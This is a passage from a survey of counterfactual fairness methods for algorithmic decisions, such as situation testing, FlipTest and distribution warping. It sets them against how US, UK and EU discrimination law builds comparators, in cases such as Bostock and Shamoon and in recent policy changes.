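Here x is Clara's record, x′ is the comparator's, d is a measure of distance and ε is the largest distance allowed. Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* comparator ("with the appropriate adjustments"), whose features are close to what Clara's would have been without the effects of her group:

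d(g(x, a), x′) ≤ ε,

where g makes the adjustment. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not say that Vincent is always the better choice. They argue that choosing any comparator is a causal modelling problem, so whoever picks Mike has also taken a view on how gender affects publications.

They compared the two approaches on the 21,790 records from the law-school survey. They invented an admission rule that adds 60 per cent of an applicant's college grade average to 40 per cent of her entrance-test score and admits her if the total is above 20.8. Ordinary situation testing represented the *ceteris paribus* approach. For the other, they used a method from their earlier paper *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), which first calculates what the applicant's grades and test score would have been in the other group and then looks for neighbours of that altered record. With 50 neighbours, the two methods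 found these numbers of possible discrimination cases:

| Protected attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 337 |
| Gender | 229 | 253 |

Race makes much more difference than sex because, in the second method's equations, being non-white lowers an applicant's grade average by 0.22 and her test score by 4.64. Her white counterpart's total is therefore higher by 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64, or about two points. By the same calculation, a woman's male counterpart has a total less than 0.2 points higher than hers.

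The 61 cases are harder to interpret. The admission rule uses only grades and test scores, so two people with identical records always get the same decision, and comparing only identical records would have produced no cases. The 61 must come from neighbours whose records differ slightly. With 500 neighbours, whose records differ more, situation testing found 108 cases.

The second method also relies on causal modelling, since it takes its adjustments from additive equations like those in the 2017 study. Álvarez and Ruggieri accept this and claim only that such tests give initial evidence, which the university could answer by justifying its rule.

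Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, test lending models by matching each applicant with the person from the other group who has the most similar financial record and the same recorded outcome, such as being a good credit risk. They leave postcodes out of the comparison because postcodes can reveal race.

Popoola and Sheppard then check whether the model reaches its scores for the same reasons in both cases. They use a technique called integrated gradients, which divides a score among the inputs, showing for example how much comes from income and how much from length of employment. They measure how far these divisions differ within each pair, from 0 for identical reasons to 1 for opposite ones. On 1,000 German credit records, with gender as the protected attribute, six existing methods averaged between 0.54 and 0.56, while a model they had trained to give matched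 people similar explanations averaged 0.21. On US mortgage records from 2024, with race as the attribute, the existing methods averaged between 0.36 and 0.40, and their model averaged 0.26.

The training directly penalised this kind of difference, so the lower figures show that it worked. It also made the model somewhat less accurate. For the German records, the chance of ranking a good risk above a bad one fell from 73.5 per cent with an ordinary model to 69.3 per cent with the penalty.

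Popoola and Sheppard say they do not claim that their matches are causally valid. Their matching would miss the kind of unfairness in the 2017 paper's bank example, because it would pair a client who defaulted after she lost a job because of prejudice with another low-income person who defaulted.

### Moving one group onto the other

In the example with ten applicants, three people in group 0 share the same match, while nobody matches the two highest scorers in group 1. The matched counterparts therefore do not look like group 1 as a whole. Optimal transport avoids this by pairing everyone in one group with a different person in the other, at the lowest total cost. For two groups of n people, it chooses the pairing f that minimises

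(1/n) × [c(x₁, f(x₁)) + … + c(xₙ, f(xₙ))],

where c is the cost of turning one record into another.

The choice of c can determine who a person's counterpart is. Pairing the ten applicants by rank moves each of the five scores by 10 points. Another pairing leaves the scores of 60, 65 and 70 unchanged and moves 50 to 75 and 55 to 80.

| Cost of a move | Total cost, pairing by rank | Total cost, other pairing |
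|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance | 500 | 1,250 |
| Distance | 50 | 50 |
| Square root of the distance | 15.8 | 10 |

Optimal transport gives the applicant with 60 a counterpart with 70 if it uses squared distances, but her counterpart has 60 if it uses the square roots of distances. The two pairings are equally good if it uses plain distances.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) turned this idea into a test for yes-or-no models. It uses the squared sum of the differences between two people's features as the cost. It then collects the "flipset", the people who get a different decision from their counterparts, and divides it into those who do better than their counterparts and those who do worse.

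Black and colleagues proved that the two parts are the same size exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. With the single cut-off of 65, for example, two applicants in group 0 do worse than their counterparts and none does better. This difference of two matches the gap in admissions, since four people are admitted from group 1 and two from group 0.

The test can also find problems that comparing selection rates would miss. Black and colleagues applied it to an artificial hiring example in which a model had learned to hire men and women at equal rates. Women who did better than their male counterparts tended to have much longer hair than women who did worse than theirs. The model had equalised the rates partly by favouring long-haired women.

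Black and colleagues also tried their test on Chicago police data about who was likely to be involved in a shooting. They deliberately built a biased model that relied heavily on drug arrests, then mapped the Black people onto the white distribution to give each a counterpart. Of the 3,683 Black people whom the model had marked as high risk, 1,290 had low-risk counterparts. Of the other 37,877, only 4 had high-risk counterparts. The test also ranked drug arrests as the feature that differed most between the 1,290 and their counterparts, so it found the bias that had been built into the model.

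Exact pairings are slow to compute for large data sets and change a lot from sample to sample, so FlipTest uses a neural network to approximate them. To see how much error this adds, Black and colleagues mapped one sample of 10,000 people onto another from the same distribution, where ideally nobody would flip. With a very complicated model, 167 people flipped in one direction and 148 in the other, so a small flipset may be noise.

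Black and colleagues say that FlipTest does not aim to show a causal link between group and decision. De Lara and colleagues proved that optimal transport gives the same counterparts as some causal models, including linear ones with additive errors, if it minimizes the average squared distance between counterparts.

In a linear additive model, changing the group shifts everyone's features by the same amount. For any pairing, the average squared distance is the square of the average shift plus the variance of the individual shifts. The average shift is the same for every pairing, because it is the difference between the two groups' averages. A pairing that shifts everyone equally has zero variance, so no other pairing can have a smaller average squared distance.

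This gives the correct counterparts only if the members of group 1 also show what the members of group 0 would have been like. That condition fails if the groups differ for some other reason, such as who applied. Optimal transport can also be completely wrong when the causal model is not additive. In the earlier coin example, the pairing that changes results least leaves every test result as it is, although a change of group would have reversed them all under one of the two causal models. De Lara and colleagues recommend transport as a substitute when the causal model is unknown, but then nobody can check whether the conditions of their theorem hold.

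### Predicting as if in a fairer world

In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) keep each person in her own group and change the world instead. They describe a "fictitious, normatively desired" world, or FiND world, in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features. In that world, a defendant still belongs to the same ethnic group, but her group has not affected her criminal record. Under the 2017 definition, by contrast, she changes groups and all the causal effects of group membership remain.

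Nobody has data from the FiND world, so Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by what they call warping, using a rank-preserving method. If a non-white defendant has fewer prior offences than 95 per cent of non-white people of the same age, the method gives him the number of prior offences that a white person of that age has at the same rank among white people. It does this for each feature that ethnicity affects, in causal order, and then for the outcome. The analyst trains the model on the warped records and warps each new person's record before making a prediction.

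For the ten applicants, this would raise the scores in group 0 to 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 and leave the scores in group 1 unchanged. A single cut-off of 70 would then admit the top three from each group. If the warping is correct, the warped scores no longer depend on group membership, so by Lemma 1 the decisions satisfy the 2017 definition.

Bothmann and colleagues tried this on the COMPAS data. In the warped world, the predicted chance of reoffending was 9.2 percentage points lower on average for non-white defendants and almost unchanged for white ones. The effect varied widely between individuals. One 63-year-old non-white man had 15 prior offences instead of 23, and his predicted chance of reoffending fell from 83 to 30 per cent. About a quarter of the non-white defendants received higher predictions in the warped world.

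Some white defendants' predictions also changed sharply, although the method had not altered their records. The predicted risk of reoffending for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94 to 53 per cent. The predictions changed because the model trained on warped data gave less weight to prior offences. Each additional offence raised the predicted odds of reoffending by about 5 per cent, compared with about 16 per cent in the model trained on the original data.

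It is not obvious why removing the effects of ethnicity should change a white woman's prediction in this way. Prior offences might predict future ones less well in a fairer world, but the warping may also have weakened a relationship unrelated to ethnicity. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method is useful only if it can remove some causal relationships without disturbing others. They present the experiment as an illustration and leave ways of measuring a warping's validity to future work.

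The method needs less than a full causal model but still a lot of causal knowledge. The analyst has to draw the graph, assume that ranks stay the same, and fit a separate equation with additive errors for each group. Someone must also decide which group sets the standard. In this example, the white defendants' records stayed as they were, but warping everyone's records towards the population average instead would give different predictions.

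A more basic difficulty is that a prediction for the FiND world may be inaccurate in ours. If a court wants to know how likely the 63-year-old is to reoffend, 83 per cent may be a better estimate than 30. Bothmann and colleagues answer that society can choose to bear the consequences of ethnic disadvantage itself instead of holding them against the defendant. That is a moral argument for using 30 per cent, and it explains why they think people outside machine learning should choose the world.

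### A hidden cause of race

Other recent methods estimate hidden variables instead of looking for counterparts. In *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from the model behind Fair K, the 2017 predictor that uses a student's estimated knowledge. They replace the direct arrow from race to first-year grades with an auxiliary variable, S′, that influences both. A second added variable and a penalty during training let the user trade accuracy for fairness.

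They tested the method on law-school students, with race as the protected attribute. The unfairness column gives the distance between the distributions of predictions in the different worlds.

| Predictor | Error | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.940 | 0 |
| All features, including race | 0.883 | 82.7 |
| All features except race | 0.917 | 12.4 |
| Fair K | 0.904 | 3.98 |
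| Auxiliary variables | 0.902 | 3.88 |

The new method did slightly better than Fair K on both measures, but both differences were smaller than the usual variation between repeated runs. The gain was larger on the Adult census records, where the new method's accuracy was 74.8 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent for Fair K and 72.4 per cent for giving everyone the same prediction.

Tian and colleagues claim to improve counterfactual fairness in the causal sense. The original data contain no counterfactual records, so they trained a neural network to summarise each student in a way that depends as little as possible on race, and then to generate a record for that student under another race. The unfairness scores are therefore accurate only to the extent that this summary captures what would have stayed the same if the student's race had been different.

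The auxiliary variable S′ adds another assumption. Because S′ causes race and not the reverse, Lemma 1 allows a predictor to depend on it, just as it allows a school to use the race of an applicant's mother. Any disadvantage the model attributes to S′ no longer counts as an effect of race. If S′ stands for something like where a student's family lives, many people would want to know why its influence on grades is acceptable.

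### Decisions that follow one another

Most of these methods deal with a single decision. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) extended rank preservation to a series of decisions, each of which affects what happens next. Its example is a programme to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Every week for 12 weeks, software used what patients reported about their pain to choose between a short automated phone call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor. Earlier research suggests that Hispanic patients often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the software might give them fewer calls from counsellors than they need.

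The method works through the weeks in order. Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 6 in the first week, which is the 80th percentile of her group. If the 80th percentile of the other group is 7, her counterfactual pain level is 7. A counsellor then calls her, and the next week she reports 5, which is the 40th percentile among members of her group who had reported 6 and received the same kind of call. Her counterfactual pain level for that week is the 40th percentile among members of the other group who had reported 7 and received that kind of call.

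The software bases its decision on both the real and the counterfactual version of the patient. The pair would be the same if she belonged to the other group, so her group cannot affect the decision except through errors in the estimates.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to records of 207 patients. The table shows the estimated percentage of decisions that would have been different if the patient had belonged to the other group.

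| Protected attribute | All data used | Attribute left out | Earlier additive method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 45 | 17 | 14 | 11 |
| Ethnicity | 46 | 17 | 18 | 10 |
| Sex | 66 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Age | 35 | 13 | 10 | 10 |

The new method did best for education and ethnicity, but for sex, leaving the attribute out worked better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sex may have little to do with reported pain, in which case the method mostly adds estimation errors.

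As Zhang and colleagues point out, these percentages depend on counterfactual pain levels that the new method itself estimated, which may favour it over the others. Their simulations are better evidence because the true counterfactuals were known. In the simulations, the new method was fairer than every alternative except choosing calls at random. In the patients' data, random choice was only slightly worse at reducing the risk of misuse. Every method had an estimated total benefit of about 57, and none beat random choice by more than half a point.

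Zhang and colleagues make a stronger causal claim than most of the other researchers. They prove that matching percentiles recovers a patient's true counterfactual pain levels if a single background factor lies behind each report and a higher value of that factor always means a higher report. Unlike additive equations, these assumptions allow the effect of group to vary with the level of pain, but they rule out any change in the order of patients who have the same history. If some Hispanic patients understate their pain a great deal and others not at all, two patients could swap places when their ethnicity changes, and the method would give both of them the wrong counterpart.

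## 2020 to 2026: counterfactual tests in discrimination law

Judges have to construct counterfactual versions of people too. A woman who says her employer dismissed her because of her sex claims that it would have kept a man in her position, and a court has to decide what that man would be like. In the United States, judges apply the "but for" test by asking whether the decision would have been the same had the person's race or sex been different. This test sounds much like the 2017 criterion, but courts normally apply it without a causal model.

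*The Causation Canon* (Sperino, 2023) found that the US Supreme Court now assumes that any causal wording in a statute requires but-for cause. This rule did not exist before 2013 and was not certain until 2020. In March 2020, in *Comcast*, a case about race discrimination in contracts, the Court told judges to ask what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white. In June it applied the same test to sex discrimination.

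### Two ways to change an employee's sex

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to dismiss anyone because of their sex. *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) combined the cases of three people whose employers had allegedly dismissed them for being gay or transgender. Gerald Bostock, a county child-welfare worker, lost his job soon after he joined a gay softball league. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that dismissing someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

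Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined a man and a woman who are both attracted to men and whom their employer considers identical in every respect but sex. If only the man loses his job, his sex made the difference.

Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that this example "loads the dice", because an employer who objects to gay staff does not consider the two employees identical. He added two more people to the comparison:

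| Employee | Attracted to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Dismissed |
| Woman | Men | Keeps job |
| Woman | Women | Dismissed |
| Man | Women | Keeps job |

In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), Justice Gorsuch compares a fired gay man with a straight woman, who keeps her job. Justice Alito compares him with a lesbian, who is also fired, and infers that the employer's motive is sexual orientation.

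One can write both comparisons as causal models in which A is the employee's sex, P is the sex of the people he is attracted to, and G is whether A and P are the same. The employer dismisses everyone for whom A and P are the same. Gorsuch holds P fixed, so changing A changes G and the employee keeps the job. Alito holds G fixed, so changing A changes P and the employee still loses the job. The justices agree about the employer's policy and every fact about the employee. No further evidence could show which of them is right, because G follows from A and P by definition.

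### Whether the test can define discrimination

Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, argue that neither the statute nor the nature of causation favours one comparison over the other. A but-for test gives a result only after someone has specified what changes and what stays fixed. In their view, that choice requires a theory of how employers ought to treat men and women, so the test cannot supply the theory. In 2019, Kohler-Hausmann had made a similar objection to experiments on race.

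Accident law, from which the Court took the test, does not have this difficulty. Suppose a driver going 65 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone hits a child. We can imagine the driver going 70 or 25 instead, and whether the child would have escaped injury depends on which speed we choose. Courts choose 25, because the driver had a duty to keep to the limit. Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann want courts to follow the same order in discrimination cases, first deciding whether the employer's policy was discriminatory, for example because it enforced a stereotype of women, and only then asking whether the policy caused the loss.

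This would make the counterfactual clear, but judges who disagree about the right comparison would probably also disagree about which policies are discriminatory, and Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann do not offer a full theory of which ones are. The ambiguity is also less general than they suggest. If an employer pays women less than men for the same work, Gorsuch's method and Alito's give the same answer. The methods differ when a trait held fixed, such as being gay, is defined in terms of sex.

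Koppelman (2022), in *Bostock and Textualism*, defends the ruling without appealing to possible worlds. He reads "because of" as referring to the employer's reasons, and holds that an employer discriminates on the basis of a trait if its decision depends on whether it finds that trait in a person. On this account, nobody can apply a rule against gay employees without classifying them by sex. Alito objects that an employer could reject everyone who ticks a box marked "homosexual" without ever learning their sex. Koppelman answers that "homosexual" is shorthand for two rules, one against men who are attracted to men and one against women who are attracted to women.

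The better argument for the majority comes from the history of laws on interracial couples. In *Pace v. Alabama* (1883), the Supreme Court upheld heavier penalties for adultery and fornication between people of different races, because Black and white offenders received the same punishment. This reasoning is like Alito's comparison, because changing one defendant's race while keeping the relationship interracial leaves the penalty the same. The Court rejected that reasoning in *McLaughlin v. Florida* (1964). Alito answers that unequal treatment of interracial couples is race discrimination because of its historical roots. That may be so, but he is then using history to choose the comparison, which is the kind of outside judgement Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann say the test needs.

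### Comparators in the UK and the EU

European law includes the comparison in its definition of discrimination. Under the EU's equality directives, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The other person is called the comparator. The words "would be" allow a court to use a hypothetical comparator if no suitable real one exists. Section 23 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases.

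The leading UK case on how closely a comparator must match the claimant is *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003). Shamoon, a chief inspector in Northern Ireland, was stopped from appraising junior officers after complaints about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors kept their appraisal role. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the two men were not valid comparators because they had not faced such complaints. Everything relevant to how her superior treated her had to match, so the right comparator was a hypothetical male chief inspector with similar complaints against him. Shamoon lost because she had not shown that such a man would have been treated better.

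A court has to know why the employer acted before it can decide which circumstances are relevant. Lord Nicholls, one of the judges, therefore suggested that tribunals could sometimes avoid arguments about comparators by asking about the employer's reasons first. Even then, matching the complaints could hide part of the problem, because if officers were quicker to complain about a woman, a man who did the job in the same way might never have drawn any. The 2017 criterion would count that difference, since the complaints would be causal descendants of her sex.

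Legislators can settle some of these questions in advance. Under the Equality Act, the difference between being married and being in a civil partnership is not material in a claim about sexual orientation. Where no such rule exists, judges face the same choice as in *Bostock*. In *Grant v South-West Trains* (1998), a railway company refused a woman travel discounts for her female partner. The EU's Court of Justice compared her with a man who had a male partner, as Alito would have done, and found no sex discrimination. The EU later prohibited discrimination at work based on sexual orientation, so a claimant like her no longer needs to prove sex discrimination.

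*Direct Discrimination without a Comparator?* (Campbell and Smith, 2015) notes that many people blame the comparator for serious problems, and discusses replacing it with a test of unfavourable treatment. *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Campbell and Smith, 2022) proposes a definition based on reasons, like Koppelman's. On that definition, someone directly discriminates when they treat a person adversely and regard that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so.

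### What the law holds fixed

In direct discrimination cases, courts usually take a person's record as it is. They ask how a law school would have treated an applicant of another race with the same test result, not what her result would have been had her race been different. In the law-school example, the applicant has A = 1 and a test result of 5, which would have been 3 with A = 0. Suppose also that U, everything else that affects the result, has the same distribution in both groups.

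| Scoring rule | Only her race changes | Her test result changes too | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10X | 50 becomes 50 | 50 becomes 30 | 20 points |
| 10(X − 2A) | 30 becomes 50 | 30 stays 30 | None |

The legal test in the second column and the 2017 criterion in the third give opposite verdicts on both rules.

Pearl regarded the direct effect of sex as a formal version of what Title VII prohibits. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this account is incomplete at best. Since 1991, an employee has also been able to win by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it.

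The last column is closer to what Americans call disparate impact and Europeans call indirect discrimination, which covers rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage without enough justification. A school that used 10X might have to explain the 20-point gap, perhaps by showing that the test predicts how well students will do. The 2017 criterion allows no such defence, although a path-specific version could if it treated the path through the test as fair.

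Comparing groups also catches some rules that the 2017 criterion permits. The school in the earlier example, which admits only applicants with a university-educated parent, satisfies the criterion but may still have to justify its rule if far fewer people in one group have such parents. The criterion can also rule out decisions that both branches of the law would allow. In the coin example, changing any applicant's group might have reversed the decision, but applicants with the same record get the same decision and the groups have equal admission rates.

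Eyer (2021), in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, points out that American courts have never settled the scope of direct discrimination, which they call disparate treatment. It might cover every decision that would have been different but for someone's race or sex, or only those in which race or sex played a conscious role. The broader reading leaves open whether the person's record may also change in the counterfactual. If it may, an employer that requires a diploma could be liable for disparate treatment of a man whose race had kept him from getting one, and a separate law of disparate impact would be much less necessary.

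In Europe, the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination matters because a defendant can often justify indirect discrimination but generally cannot justify direct discrimination. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing body of scholarship that applies the rules on direct discrimination to some algorithms. The British case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows how a rule that never mentions sex can be direct discrimination. The council let people of state pension age use its swimming pool for free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but only he had to pay, because men reached pension age at 65 and women at 60. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination. The result depended on keeping his age fixed, rather than his pension status, when considering how the council would have treated him if he were a woman. An algorithm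 that used pension status could be unlawful for the same reason.

### Race as an input to a fair score

The rule 10(X − 2A) meets the 2017 criterion because it uses race to subtract the estimated effect of race, but using race this way makes the rule hard to defend in an American court. In *Manhart* (1978), which Gorsuch relied on in *Bostock*, an employer in Los Angeles made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The statistics appeared accurate, and the employer wanted to treat men and women equally as groups. The Supreme Court still ruled against the employer, because an individual woman would have paid less if she had been a man. Similarly, an applicant with A = 1 and a test result of 5 would score 20 points more if her form gave the other race, and equal average scores for the two groups would not be a defence.

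Other rules lead to the same conclusion. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race or sex. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against universities that considered applicants' race in admissions. Koppelman's account of discrimination would not help the school either, because a formula that contains A makes the score depend on the applicant's race.

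A race-blind program may be legally safer even if it is less fair by the 2017 criterion. In an abstract featured in *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026), Edwin Eboigbe places rules deliberately written into code under disparate-treatment law, and patterns that a system learns from skewed data under disparate-impact law. By that division, a school that subtracts points for race faces a disparate-treatment claim, while a school that uses 10X and reproduces the gap faces a disparate-impact claim, which it can answer by justifying the test.

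The school could argue that the court should compare applicants with the same U, who all get the same score whatever their race. But U is X − 2A, so its definition refers to race, just as the definition of being gay refers to sex. The majority in *Bostock* refused to hold that kind of trait fixed. The school would also have to persuade a judge that its causal model is correct, while the applicant could simply point to her test result.

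A more promising argument concerns the purpose of the classification. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, an article on state algorithms, notes that the US Constitution prohibits most uses of sex as a proxy for other traits but permits some that track "real differences" between men and women. It proposes that courts ask why sex predicts the trait in question, and presume the classification unlawful if past injustice is the likely reason. This presumption, applied literally, would count against using A in the law-school example, because the schools there are unequal. However, the article aims to stop the state from compounding injustice, and a school that uses A to remove an unfair advantage can argue that it does the opposite. This is a good reason for courts to treat uses that remove an unfair advantage differently from those that compound injustice, but it does not overcome the specific ban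 on adjusting employment tests or the 2023 ruling on admissions.

A school could also use race only while designing and testing the model, so that the finished formula treats two people with identical records alike. This will not work if the test result X is the only feature, since any score that rises with X also changes when race changes X. A school with data on applicants' previous schools could instead use the earlier rule 10(X − 2S), which subtracts the effect of school funding and satisfies the 2017 criterion if race affects test results only through funding. That rule is probably easier to defend, although a court might still ask whether the school chose it for a racial purpose.

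### The law in late 2026

In April 2025, US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and required agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The order did not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so employees can still sue under them.

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, responded with *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact claims remain lawful and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes by order or memorandum. They add that state agencies and private litigants can enforce civil rights laws. The guidance creates no new rights or obligations, so its practical importance depends on which cases the states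 bring.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants or students, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Title VII, the Equality Act and the AI Act do not name or require counterfactual fairness, and no regulator appears to require it. Satisfying the criterion therefore does not automatically protect a school or employer from a discrimination claim. In the United States, if the school or employer satisfied it by adjusting scores for race, the adjustment formula could be the plaintiff's best evidence.
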